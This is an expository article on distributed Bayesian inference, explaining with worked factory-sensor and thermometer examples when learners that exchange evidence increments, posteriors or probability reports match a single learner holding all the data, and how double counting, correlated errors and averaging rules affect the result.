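# When cooperating learners that share information match a single learner with all the data

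## What it means for separate learners to match a single one

Evidence about a question is often spread across several places. Each weather station records one valley, each hospital keeps its own patients' files, and the members of a committee have read different papers. The theory of distributed inference is about when separate learners can exchange messages and reach the conclusion that a single learner would reach with all the evidence. A learner is anything that forms an estimate from data and can revise it: a person, a program attached to a sensor, a statistical model, a language model. Statisticians, economists, engineers and computer scientists have worked on the problem. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, trace one line of this work from pooling expert opinions to tracking targets with sensor networks and to machine learning on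 data that never leave their owners' devices.

Whether separate learners can match a single learner with all the data depends on what they send and how their pieces of evidence relate to one another.

### One machine and three sensors

Suppose there are two hypotheses about a factory machine: it is faulty or it is sound. The staff know from long experience that one in five machines of this type has a fault, so the prior, the probability of a fault before anyone looks at a sensor, is 20%. Three learners then watch one sensor each. Each sensor either raises an alarm or stays quiet, and it is right 70% of the time, so it raises an alarm with probability 0.7 if the machine is faulty and 0.3 if it is sound. These are the likelihoods of an alarm, its probabilities under the two hypotheses.

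Suppose one learner's alarm goes off. Out of 1,000 such machines, 200 are faulty, and the alarm goes off for 140 of them. It also goes off for 240 of the 800 machines without a fault. So 140 of the 380 machines with an alarm are faulty, or about 37%. This is the learner's posterior, its probability of a fault after taking the evidence into account. If the alarm had not gone off, the posterior would have been 60 out of 620, just under 10%.

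So even after an alarm from a sensor that is right 70% of the time, the machine is more likely to be sound than faulty. Many people find this surprising because they look at the likelihoods and forget the prior, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. Annie Liang's lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, give a starker example. One person in a hundred has a medical condition, and a test gives the right result 95% of the time. A positive result is 19 times as likely in someone with the condition as in someone without it, yet a person who tests positive probably does not have it.

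The arithmetic is easier in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. An alarm multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods, 0.7/0.3 or 7/3, giving 7 to 12, which is again 37%. In general, posterior odds equal prior odds times the factor that the data contribute. Turing (2015) named this rule the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that became public only decades later. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are also 1 to 4. Two in three of those who die of heart failure die in bed, against one in four of the others. If a man died in bed, the odds that he died of heart failure are therefore 2 to 3.

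Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the prior log-odds of a fault are −1.39, an alarm adds 0.85, and a quiet sensor subtracts 0.85. The amount added or subtracted is called the evidence increment, or log-likelihood ratio. It depends only on the new observation, not on what the learner believed beforehand. *Making Consensus Tractable*, a 2010 paper on how groups of Bayesian agents reach agreement, uses log-likelihood ratios because they add up across learners whose signals are conditionally independent, a condition explained below.

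### The yardstick

Centralised inference is the conclusion that one learner would reach if it had every learner's observations. The resulting probability distribution is the pooled posterior. For three alarms, the probability of a fault under this distribution is about 76%. Koliander and colleagues call this distribution the oracle posterior and treat it as the ideal result of combining local beliefs. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models* (2019) also uses a central node that observes everything as the benchmark for a network of agents.

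The standard is the estimate of a single learner with all the data, rather than the average or majority opinion, because no other use of the same evidence does better on average. Making this precise requires a measure of how bad an estimate is, and two are in general use. Let p be the reported probability of a fault, and let y be 1 if the machine turns out faulty and 0 if sound.

- Squared error, also called the Brier score, is (p − y)². It runs from 0 to 1.
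- Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what actually happened. It starts at 0 and has no upper limit: a learner that reports 0% for a fault and then meets one suffers an infinite loss.

Some authors reverse the signs so that high scores are good, or halve the squared error, but neither change affects which report is best. Both measures are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes to be true (MacKay, 2025, *Who has the best probabilities?*).

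The pooled posterior is the right yardstick because it has the lowest expected squared error of any report based on the same readings. If q is the probability of a fault given the three readings, a report of p has an expected squared error of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only more evidence can reduce the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q, the pooled posterior. This holds for each pattern of readings, so it also holds on average over all of them. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) prove the general version in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Under any strictly proper loss, the expected loss is at its minimum when the forecast is the true conditional distribution given the evidence, and essentially only then. The result still applies when the learners talk, vote or average, because their final report depends only on the same readings. The argument also covers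 choices between actions, such as whether to stop the machine, where the best rule picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the pooled posterior.

The same formula gives the price of falling short. Under squared error it is (p − q)², so a report that misses by ten percentage points costs 0.01, *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) calculates, wherever the true probability lies. For a numerical quantity such as a temperature, the unavoidable part is the variance of the outcome, and the price is the squared distance between the two means, according to the table of losses in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024). Under log loss the price is

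q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It punishes errors near certainty much more heavily. Reporting 40% when the pooled posterior is 50% costs 0.02, while reporting 1% when it is 11% costs 0.17, although the squared error is the same in both cases.

For the three sensors, the expected losses of a learner that makes the best use of what it holds are these:

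| Evidence held | Expected squared error | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (prior only) | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| One reading | 0.143 | 0.447 |
| All three readings | 0.112 | 0.358 |

Communication can reduce a lone learner's error here by at most the difference between the last two rows, which is 0.031 in squared error or 0.089 in log loss. A communication method that achieves the full reduction matches centralised inference.

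The guarantee holds only on average and assumes a correct model. In a particular case, the learner with less evidence can be closer to the truth. All three sensors give an alarm on 2.7% of machines with no fault, and the learner that received only one of those alarms is then less wrong than the learner that received all three. Extra evidence can also make a learner less accurate if it misjudges how reliable that evidence is. If the sensors are right only 55% of the time, three alarms justify a probability of about 31%. A central learner that still assumes they are right 70% of the time will report 76%, while the lone learner's 37% is much closer to the correct figure.

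### Common prior, conditional independence, sufficient statistics

Most results on matching a central learner rest on some combination of three ideas.

A common prior means that all learners start from the same probability distribution. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) uses a definition in which this distribution covers the event and every learner's private information jointly. Each of the three learners therefore knows how accurate the other sensors are, as well as the 20% starting probability. A learner that hears another report "37%" can then infer that the other's sensor sounded. Without a common prior, the report would be ambiguous, because a learner that started at 58% and had a quiet sensor would also report 37%. Real learners may not have a common prior. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) considers perfect Bayesians, learners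 that know the distribution only through a training sample, and a setting with no distribution at all.

Conditional independence means that once the truth is known, one learner's observations don't help predict another's. It is easy to confuse with plain independence, which the three sensors lack. If one sensor sounds, the chance that a second will sound rises from 38% to about 45%, because the first alarm makes a fault more likely. But if the machine is known to be faulty, the second sensor has a 70% chance of sounding whether or not the first did. Conditional independence fails when the sensors share a cause of error, such as a loose cable or a passing truck. In the extreme case, three displays all repeat one sensor. Three alarms then justify only a 37% probability of a fault, but a learner that adds up three evidence increments gets 76% because it counts one observation three times.

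A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that loses nothing relevant to the hypothesis. Suppose each learner takes ten readings, each with its own independent error. The order of alarms and silences is then irrelevant and the number of alarms is sufficient, so anyone who knows that number arrives at the same posterior as someone with the full list. Koliander and colleagues show that, under conditional independence, if every learner sends a summary that is sufficient for its own data, the summaries together are sufficient for all the data. Without conditional independence this can fail, because separate summaries need not preserve the relations between one learner's data and another's. In an example from Kong and Schoenebeck, the summaries can lose all the relevant information. Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and the event to predict is whether the two coins differ. Either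 coin alone leaves the probability at one half, so an empty message is a sufficient summary of it. If both send empty messages, the probability stays at one half, although the two coins together determine the answer.

### What learners can send

The forms of message differ in how much of the evidence survives in them.

Raw observations carry the most information. A receiver with the full record of readings, including their times, can do anything a central learner could, such as notice that two sensors always sound in the same minute. An evidence increment reduces the record to one number for the question at hand, which is +0.85 or −0.85 for a single reading. It leaves out whatever might bear on other questions, including any sign of a shared cause. A probability, such as 37%, combines the increment with the prior, so a receiver has to know the prior to separate them.

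A learner conveys even less if it announces only a decision, "faulty" or "sound", according to which it thinks more probable. It puts the probability of a fault at 37% after an alarm and 10% when the sensor is quiet, so it announces "sound" in either case and the announcement carries no information. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, a survey of mathematical models of social learning, connect the two kinds of message to what a learner is trying to do. A learner that minimises squared error chooses its own posterior as its action, which shows its belief to anyone watching, while one that only wants to be right as often as possible rounds that belief to 0 or 1. They warn that models which differ only in how much the actions reveal can have very different outcomes.

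Two other forms of message do not fit on this scale. First, learners may send fitted models. In federated learning, many devices each fit a statistical model to their own data, and a central server combines the models without seeing the data. How much information the combined model keeps depends on the type of model and the method of combining. Second, a learner that already knows the answer may send chosen examples, as a teacher does. A few well-chosen examples can teach more than a large random sample, provided the receiver knows how the teacher chooses them. A receiver that mistakes three selected alarms for three random readings will draw badly wrong conclusions.

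### Agreement, the pooled answer and time

Learners can come to agree without having pooled their knowledge. Mossel and Tamuz distinguish the two, and Kong and Schoenebeck ask separately whether the learners agree within a reasonable time and whether the estimate they agree on is the one their combined information supports.

Learners can agree and still be far from the answer their pooled data would give. If all three sensors sound an alarm and the learners exchange only verdicts, they all say from the start that the machine has no fault, yet on the pooled data a fault is three times as likely as no fault. Richer messages do not always help. Alice and Bob can exchange exact probabilities indefinitely, and both will still say one half. Agreement theorems settle whether Bayesian learners with a common prior who keep exchanging estimates end up with the same number. In *From Agreement to Asymptotic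 Learning*, Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2011) ask a separate question, which is how much of its initial information a group has aggregated once it agrees, however it reached agreement.

Whether separate learners match a single one also depends on when they are compared. Many theorems describe the limit of endless rounds of messages or endless data, which can hide large differences before that point. For example, a learner that gives every sensor reading half its proper weight will still become certain that a machine is faulty as independent readings from it accumulate, just as a learner that weighs them correctly will. But after ten readings with seven alarms, the correct posterior is 88%, while the learner that underweights the readings is still at 58%. Restricting communication has a similar effect. A learner that may send only a few bits must round its probability, and when learners talk only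 to their neighbours, a reading takes time to cross the network.

Mossel and Tamuz use "learning" for the case in which the agents' final estimates point to the true state of the world, which is different from matching centralised inference, where the agents hold the pooled posterior whether or not it is right. With three readings per machine, the pooled posterior is often some way from the truth, so a group can match it perfectly and still misjudge the machine. With unlimited independent readings, the pooled posterior converges on the truth, and a group can also reach the truth even if it wastes most of its evidence.

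## Sharing observations and evidence

If every learner sends its raw observations to all the others, each one holds all the data, so its inference is centralised by definition. But the receivers must know how to interpret the observations. For example, a learner cannot use an alarm from an unfamiliar sensor without knowing that sensor's error rates. If the sender shares an evidence increment instead, it applies its own sensor's error rates and sends only the resulting change in the odds, so the receivers don't need to know the error rates. Under the right conditions, they can infer as much from the increment as from the raw observation.

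### Why adding increments is exact

Write h for a hypothesis and D₁, …, Dₙ for the data of n learners. By Bayes' rule, the pooled posterior is

P(h | D₁, …, Dₙ) ∝ P(h) × P(D₁, …, Dₙ | h),

where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that makes the probabilities sum to one". Under conditional independence, the joint likelihood on the right is the product of the separate likelihoods, so

P(h | D₁, …, Dₙ) ∝ P(h) × P(D₁ | h) × … × P(Dₙ | h).

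The prior appears once, and each learner's data appear in a single factor, which that learner can compute alone. In log-odds the product becomes a sum, so for three alarms on the factory machine the receivers add −1.39 + 0.85 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.16. This corresponds to a probability of 76%, the same as a central learner would report.

Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, prove the result for teams that pool their evidence repeatedly. After each round, the shared belief becomes the prior for the next, and the learners send only the evidence they have gathered since. If the shared belief equals the central posterior after one round, it also does after the next, and so after every later round. The learners may choose where to look based on what the team has found, because that choice depends on the truth only through data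 already counted. But the result holds only if one learner's actions do not change what another observes.

The same addition works when the unknown is a number. Suppose two learners want the temperature of a bearing. Their prior has mean 60 degrees and variance 5, and each thermometer has normally distributed errors with variance 2.5. The convenient quantity is precision, which is one divided by the variance. Each learner sends two numbers, the precision of its reading and the reading multiplied by that precision:

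| | Precision | Precision × value |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (60 degrees) | 0.2 | 12.0 |
| First learner's increment (66 degrees) | 0.4 | 26.4 |
| Second learner's increment (63 degrees) | 0.4 | 25.2 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 63.6 |

The pooled posterior has variance 1/1.0 = 1 and mean 63.6/1.0 = 63.6 degrees. Two numbers would still be enough to summarize a thousand readings from one thermometer.

When learners estimate unknown frequencies, the increments they share are counts. For example, they might want to know how often machines fail because of the belt, the bearing or the wiring. A standard prior, the Dirichlet distribution, acts like a set of imaginary past cases, such as one of each kind. If one learner has seen 4 belt failures and 1 bearing failure, and another has seen 2 belt, 2 bearing and 1 wiring failure, adding their counts to the imaginary cases gives 7, 4 and 2. The probability that the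 next failure is a belt failure is then 7/13. The total count should equal the number of imaginary cases plus the number of real ones, so the learners can easily check that no case was counted twice.

All three cases belong to conjugate exponential families, in which applying Bayes' rule means adding to the numbers in a list of fixed length. Wu and colleagues point out that beliefs held in a learned representation fall outside these families, so their proof does not cover them. Even within the families, a fixed-size summary can be larger than the data. In one of their tasks, robots map a field described by 144 features, and an increment takes about 19 kilobytes, while the raw observations would take 17 bytes. The reason to send increments in that task is that the receiver needs no model of the sender's sensor.

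### Sending posteriors, and counting the prior twice

Learners often send their posteriors instead, since these are what they have to hand. Each posterior contains the prior as a factor, so the product of n posteriors contains n copies of it, and the receiver has to divide out all but one:

pooled posterior ∝ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) / (prior)ⁿ⁻¹,

where qᵢ is the posterior of learner i. After three alarms, each learner has odds of 7 to 12. The product of the three is about 0.2 to 1. Dividing by the prior odds of 1 to 4 twice raises this to 3.2 to 1, or 76% again. A receiver that forgets the division gets 17%, which is lower than the 20% from which everyone started. Three alarms have made the machine look safer.

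Division and addition give the same answer when the receiver knows what the posteriors have in common. In *Causal Influence in Federated Edge Inference*, Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues (2024) point out that sending a posterior is essentially equivalent to sending a likelihood when the receiver is a server that combines agents' beliefs and remembers the last combined belief. In *Federated Posterior Sharing for Multi-Agent Systems in Uncertain Environments*, Wang, Wu and Imani (2025) use the division form for agents that explore a partly known environment and exchange posteriors instead of raw data. In their simulations, the method produced more accurate beliefs and better decisions than several existing methods, most clearly when the agents' priors differed and uncertainty was high.

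Forgetting the division does more damage when the learners exchange beliefs repeatedly. Suppose the three learners take no further readings, but each adopts the uncorrected product as its belief and they multiply again. The probability of a fault falls from 17% to 0.8% after the second round, and to about one in two million after the third. The weight of the prior grows from 1 to 3, 9 and 27, and the weight of the first alarms grows too. For numerical quantities, the precision grows at least n-fold in every round, whatever the data, so the learners become certain of a value even though they have barely measured it.

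*Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) simulated this failure with agents searching for an object on a network of locations. Each agent could detect with 80% reliability whether the object was at its own location, and received the others' posteriors as observations. In one simulation, two agents began with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13, and the experimenters stopped them from moving to gather evidence. Their confidence in those locations still rose because each fed the other's belief back to it, which the paper describes as an echo chamber. In another, four agents began with a strong but mistaken belief that the object was at location 1. All of them eventually went there and failed to see it, but the incoming beliefs outweighed this observation and they could not rule the location out, an effect the paper calls self-doubt.

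To correct this, they had the agents send only the likelihood of each new observation, and both effects disappeared under the same starting conditions. But agents that shared likelihoods found the object only about as often as agents that shared posteriors, over all combinations of starting points and object locations with five runs of each. Both did better than agents that did not communicate. The test counted a success when any agent found the object, which an overconfident agent can still do, so it did not measure how well the agents' probabilities matched the evidence. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a robot search task, where double counting distorted the team's beliefs but lowered its reward only if the shared prior was wrong.

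### Different priors, different questions, missing messages

Besides conditional independence, the exact result assumes that the learners start from the same prior, consider the same hypotheses, use correct likelihoods, and receive every message exactly once. Most of these conditions can be relaxed without losing the result.

Two learners with different priors can still exchange log-odds increments if they agree on how reliable the sensors are. Each adds the increments to its own prior log-odds. If one learner starts at 20% and the other at 50%, three alarms bring the first to 76% and the second to 93%. Each reaches the same posterior as a central learner with its prior and all the data, although the two learners disagree. Their log-odds still differ by 1.39 however much evidence they share.

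Exchanging posteriors is riskier here, since the receiver may divide out the wrong prior. After one alarm, the learner that started at 50% reports 70%. If the other learner assumes a shared prior of 20%, it infers that the alarm multiplied the odds by more than 9, when the true factor was 7/3.

Adding the learners' increments does not correct errors in their likelihoods. A learner that overestimates its sensor's reliability sends too large an increment. The sum still equals what a central learner with the same mistaken belief would conclude, so the cooperating learners match the central learner, but both are wrong. If the learners had shared the raw alarms, a receiver with better knowledge of that sensor could have corrected the error.

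Learners may also care about different, overlapping questions. In an example from *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (Dagan and Ahmed, 2021), two agents track the same target, and each also estimates a constant bias in its own sensor. If the target stands still, the two biases are conditionally independent given its position, so the agents can exchange only what they know about the position. If the target moves, the biases are conditionally independent only given its whole path, so an agent that tracks only the current position misses some of the dependence and can become overconfident. There is still a strong incentive to keep messages narrow. For 30 robots with four position variables each, the full joint distribution has 120 variables, while a robot that tracks only itself and three neighbours needs 16.

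Lost messages are fairly harmless when learners share increments. Wu and colleagues prove that adding any subset of the increments gives a genuine posterior for the data behind that subset. If the unknown is fixed, a late increment can be added when it arrives. Dividing out a shared belief is less robust to lost messages. For example, two learners that missed the last update might each send a posterior with precision 1.5. If the receiver multiplies these posteriors and divides out the current shared belief, which has precision 4, the result has precision 1.5 + 1.5 − 4 = −1, which no distribution can have.

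Whether learners share observations or evidence, a receiver can count a repeated message twice, because the copy looks the same as new evidence. If every pair of learners has a direct link, a receiver can keep a list of the increments it has already added. This is much harder when learners also pass on what they have received from others.

### Loops and the channel filter

In most networks, some pairs of learners have no direct link, so evidence has to travel between them through intermediaries. Suppose learners A, B and C form a chain with B in the middle, and each has had one alarm. After they exchange increments with their neighbours, B has all three alarms, while A and C have two each. If B then sends A its total, A counts both its own alarm and B's twice and arrives at 95%. If B sends only its own readings, A never receives the evidence from C's alarm.

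The solution for chains and other simple networks starts from a rule about sets. What two learners know together is what the first knows, plus what the second knows, minus what they have in common. Durrant-Whyte (2001), in *Multi Sensor Data Fusion*, derives the matching rule for probabilities. If Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the data behind two learners' beliefs about x, then, up to a constant,

ln P(x | Zᵢ ∪ Zⱼ) = ln P(x | Zᵢ) + ln P(x | Zⱼ) − ln P(x | Zᵢ ∩ Zⱼ).

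When two learners have only the prior in common, this is the division form for n = 2. The last term is hard to find because each learner knows its own data but not where the other's came from.

Grime and Durrant-Whyte (1994), in *Data Fusion in Decentralized Sensor Networks*, described an algorithm that gives the same result as a centralised system, although no node knows the layout of the network. They ran it on an industrial process-control rig with more than 150 sensors and 30 processors. The algorithm, known as the channel filter, keeps a running total for each link of the information sent along it in both directions. Before a node sends anything, it subtracts this total from what it now knows.

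After the first exchange in the chain, the record for the link between A and B is 1.69, the total for the two alarms that have crossed it. B now holds 2.54. It subtracts 1.69 and sends A the remaining 0.85, which is C's alarm. A adds this and has now counted each of the three alarms once.

This works because a chain is a tree, a network with exactly one path between any two nodes. Cutting any link of a tree splits it in two, so whatever the learners at the two ends have in common, apart from the original prior, must have crossed that link. The record on the link is therefore complete. Durrant-Whyte also describes the method's practical advantages. The message on a link stays the same size as the network grows. If a link fails for a while, the unsent information accumulates and goes out in one message when the link returns. The drawback is delay, since a reading has to cross every link between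 its source and its destination. If the quantity being estimated changes over time, a learner that receives an old reading has to project its estimate back to the time of that reading, add the evidence and project forward again.

If A and C are also linked, the three form a loop. After one exchange, everyone has all three alarms and the correct 76%. In the next exchange, B sends C's alarm to A because B's record for that link doesn't include it, but A already received the alarm directly from C. C makes the same mistake with B's alarm, and A ends up at 95%. Further exchanges push it higher. Durrant-Whyte compares the problem to people hearing the same rumour from several acquaintances and taking it for independent confirmation.

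In a triangle the problem is easy to solve, because the learners are all directly linked and none needs to forward anything. In larger networks with loops, learners generally cannot work out from local records what information they have in common. Durrant-Whyte gives three ways to handle this. The learners can label every piece of data with its origin, which becomes unmanageable as the data and the network grow. They can agree to leave some links unused so that the rest form a tree, and choose a new tree when a link fails. Or they can use a rule that is safe however much their information overlaps but loses some precision.

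### When the sensors' errors are correlated

Loops make initially independent evidence dependent. Sensors can also have correlated errors from the start, and a record of past messages doesn't help correct for those.

Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature. The errors of the first have variance 1, those of the second have variance 4, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Both are right on average. A learner that gives weight w to the first reading and 1 − w to the second has an error variance of

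w² + 4(1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w) = 1 + 3(1 − w)².

The variance is smallest at w = 1, so the best combination ignores the second thermometer and has variance 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the second thermometer's error equals the first one's plus unrelated noise of variance 3, so the second reading adds nothing for someone who already has the first.

Learners that assume independence add the precisions, 1 and 0.25, and report a variance of 1/1.25 = 0.8. With the resulting weight of 0.8 on the first reading, the formula gives an actual variance of 1.12. The combined estimate is therefore worse than the first thermometer's reading alone, which has a variance of 1, even though the learners report a variance one-fifth lower.

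With a known correlation, the minimum can be found for any pair of estimates. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, present the general solution, the Bar-Shalom–Campo formulas. For two numerical estimates with variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, the lowest possible variance is

(v₁v₂ − c²) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c).

A second sensor can be useful even when its errors are correlated with the first's. If the correlation between the thermometers were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the best combination would have variance 0.54, lower than the 0.8 for independent errors. This combination gives the second reading a negative weight, which cancels part of the error the two share. A central learner that knows the correlation can do this, but learners that send separate increments cannot, because an increment computed from one thermometer contains no information about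 its relation to the other.

In practice the correlation is often unknown. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a 2026 robotics text, lists common causes of correlation: sensors may reuse the same map or prior, one data stream may already include measurements from another, or two trackers may both fail to predict the same movement of their target. It first recommends exchanging innovations (the differences between new measurements and their predicted values) where possible, because these are closer to independent across learners than full posteriors are. It also recommends comparing prediction errors with the claimed variances. A persistent mismatch means somebody has overlooked a correlation, a timing error or a fault in the noise model.

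### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection is the standard rule for combining two estimates when nobody knows how their errors are related. Given estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances v₁ and v₂, it chooses a number ω between 0 and 1 and computes

1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂,

x = v × (ωx₁/v₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/v₂).

This rule differs from the one for independent estimates only in its weights, which are ω and 1 − ω instead of 1 and 1. The learner usually chooses the ω that minimizes v.

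The rule guarantees that the error variance is never larger than the reported v, whatever the correlation, so long as v₁ and v₂ do not themselves understate the errors of the original estimates. The proof for a single number is short. If e₁ and e₂ are the two errors, the error of x is v × (ωe₁/v₁ + (1 − ω)e₂/v₂). The square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares. The expected squared error of x is therefore at most

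v² × (ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂) = v.

The correlation appears nowhere in the argument.

For the two thermometers, v is smallest at ω = 1, so the rule keeps the first reading and reports a variance of 1. This is the best possible answer if the correlation is 0.5. If the errors were independent, the learners would have missed a reduction in variance from 1 to 0.8. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, a 2026 treatment of the mathematics, considers two estimates that both have variance 1. Independent errors would justify a variance of 0.5, but covariance intersection reports 1 for every choice of ω. At ω = 1/2, the estimate is the same average that the independent rule would give, and only the stated uncertainty differs. If the errors are independent, this overstated uncertainty will lead a learner to give too much weight to the next reading.

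Covariance intersection helps more when the estimates are precise about different things. Suppose one sensor locates an object with variance 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and another sensor does the reverse. With ω at one half, the combined estimate has a variance of 1.8 in both directions, whereas either sensor alone has a variance of 9 in one direction. Forsling and colleagues show that in such a case the combined variance is still twice what could be achieved with independent errors, which here is 0.9.

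Whether a better rule exists depends on what the learners know. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the tightest guaranteed bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown, but it may not be the tightest for three or more. Correlations are also rarely completely unknown, since engineers often know that two sensors share some noise but not how much. Ajgl and Straka (2024) describe partial knowledge as an active area of research in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, while methods for completely unknown correlations have matured.

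The same idea extends to yes-or-no questions. Kayaalp and colleagues consider a server that knows neither the agents' likelihood models nor how their data depend on one another. The server takes a weighted geometric average of the reported beliefs, raising each to a power and multiplying the results. Because the powers sum to one, evidence that every agent holds counts only once, as does a shared prior. With equal weights, three alarms on the factory machine give 37%, which is right if they are three displays of one sensor but far too low if they come from three independent sensors.

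## Reporting a probability once

Learners can report a probability even when they cannot share their evidence. A hospital may be unable to release patients' files, for example, and a juror may struggle to describe what struck her about a defendant's manner. Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, considers a group whose members all assign 70% to a hypothesis and asks what the group should believe. If they all have the same evidence, 70% is a reasonable answer, but if each has separate evidence, the right answer can be much higher or lower. Under certain conditions, the group can calculate this answer exactly without anyone disclosing their evidence.

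### Corrected pooling

Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer. Let O be the odds of "yes" given everything that all n learners know, which may include public evidence as well as a common prior. Learner i also has private evidence with likelihood ratio Lᵢ, so the odds it reports are

Oᵢ = O × Lᵢ.

If the learners' private evidence is conditionally independent given the answer and the shared information, the odds given all the evidence are O × L₁ × … × Lₙ. The receiver doesn't know the likelihood ratios, but it can replace each Lᵢ with Oᵢ/O:

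pooled odds = O × (O₁/O) × … × (Oₙ/O) = (O₁ × … × Oₙ) / Oⁿ⁻¹.

This rule is corrected pooling, the odds form of the previous section's division rule. Bordley (1982) derived a multiplicative formula from axioms in *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments*, and Dietrich derived one for any number of hypotheses.

Suppose three learners start from even odds and each report 0.7. Each report corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, so the pooled odds are (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.927, whereas the average of the reports is 0.7.

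Suppose the learners have also seen a public inspection that on its own raises the probability to 0.6, or odds of 1.5. With the same private evidence as before, each now has odds of 3.5 and reports 0.778. Multiplying the three odds gives 42.9, a probability of 0.977, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 1.5² removes the two extra counts and gives odds of 19.1, or the correct probability of 0.950.

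The same three reports of 0.7 can therefore lead to very different conclusions, depending on where the learners started:

| Shared probability before private evidence | Pooled result of three reports of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.986 |
| 0.5 | 0.927 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 |
| 0.9 | 0.136 |

In the last row, three learners who each consider "yes" likely should together consider it unlikely. Each started with a probability of 0.9 and found evidence that lowered it to 0.7. Three such pieces of evidence together lower it from 0.9 to 0.136. Dietrich explains more generally that, for the same reports, a higher prior means the private evidence supported the hypothesis less.

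Learners with different priors need to report both their prior and their posterior. The receiver divides the posterior odds by the prior odds to recover each learner's evidence, then applies all the evidence to its own prior.

Corrected pooling counts evidence more than once when it reaches several learners but not all of them. In Dietrich's jury example, jurors 1 and 3 have heard one witness, jurors 2 and 3 have heard another, and each juror has also noticed something the others haven't. Suppose the odds of guilt start even and each of these five pieces of evidence doubles them. The jurors then report odds of 4, 4 and 8, and corrected pooling gives 128 to 1, although five doublings make only 32 to 1. Dietrich's more general method also asks subgroups for their odds based on what their members share. Here the pair of jurors 1 and 3 would report odds of 2, as would the pair of jurors 2 and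 3, and dividing 128 by both gives 32. But n learners may need as many as 2ⁿ − 1 reports, which is over a thousand for ten learners. Where possible, it is simpler for the jurors to tell everyone what the witnesses said before they pool their probabilities.

Clemen (1986), in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities*, objected that a related rule for combining a decision maker's probability with an expert's cannot express how the two judgements depend on each other. To model this dependence, the decision maker has to specify the complicated likelihood that the rule was designed to avoid. The problem also arises with language models. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) multiplies the probabilities that several models assign to an answer, which is exact only if their private knowledge is conditionally independent. This is less likely when the models' training data overlap.

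### What averages are good for

People often average probabilities instead. A linear pool averages the probabilities themselves, while a geometric, or logarithmic, pool averages their log-odds. Either can give some learners more weight than others, as long as the weights add up to one. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the linear pool with equal weights gives 0.55, the geometric pool 0.57, and corrected pooling from an even prior 0.63. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, prove that for any two reports these three results fall on the same side of one half. With two reports, counting correct yes-or-no verdicts therefore can't distinguish these rules.

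The linear pool is exact when the reports describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, a question about "Cambridge" could refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of "yes" is 0.30 for one city and 0.80 for the other, and the question is equally likely to mean either, the overall probability is 0.55. Multiplying the odds would treat the two reports as evidence about the same city.

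In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) defend linear pooling as a fair procedure but not as a way to combine evidence. Under a linear pool, the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, so nobody can change it by adding other events to the agenda. When there are more than two possible states of the world, linear pools are the only rules with this property that also leave unanimous opinions unchanged. But leaving unanimous opinions unchanged is a mistake if the members reached the same probability from separate evidence.

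Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for learners who share all their evidence but interpret it differently. If new evidence reaches everyone, geometric pooling gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling. Its weights add up to one, so the shared evidence counts only once. *Support for geometric pooling*, by Baccelli and Stewart, also identifies restrictive conditions under which geometric pooling matches full Bayesian updating on the reports.

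The three rules can give very different results when learners have strong evidence against different possibilities. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One forecaster looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees a monster. Each gives 0.04% to the bed it checked and 49.98% to each of the others. The linear pool gives the third bed 49.98%, and the geometric pool gives it 94.6%. Corrected pooling with equal priors on the three beds gives it 99.8%, which is right if the two searches are conditionally independent.

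Real evidence often falls between complete overlap and conditional independence. In another of Neyman's examples, two forecasters predict tomorrow's toss of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Each sees one toss come up heads and reports 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the pooled answer should be 2/3, which both averages give. If they saw different tosses, it should be 3/4. Corrected pooling gives 4/5, which is too high because the tosses are independent given the coin's bias but not given tomorrow's result.

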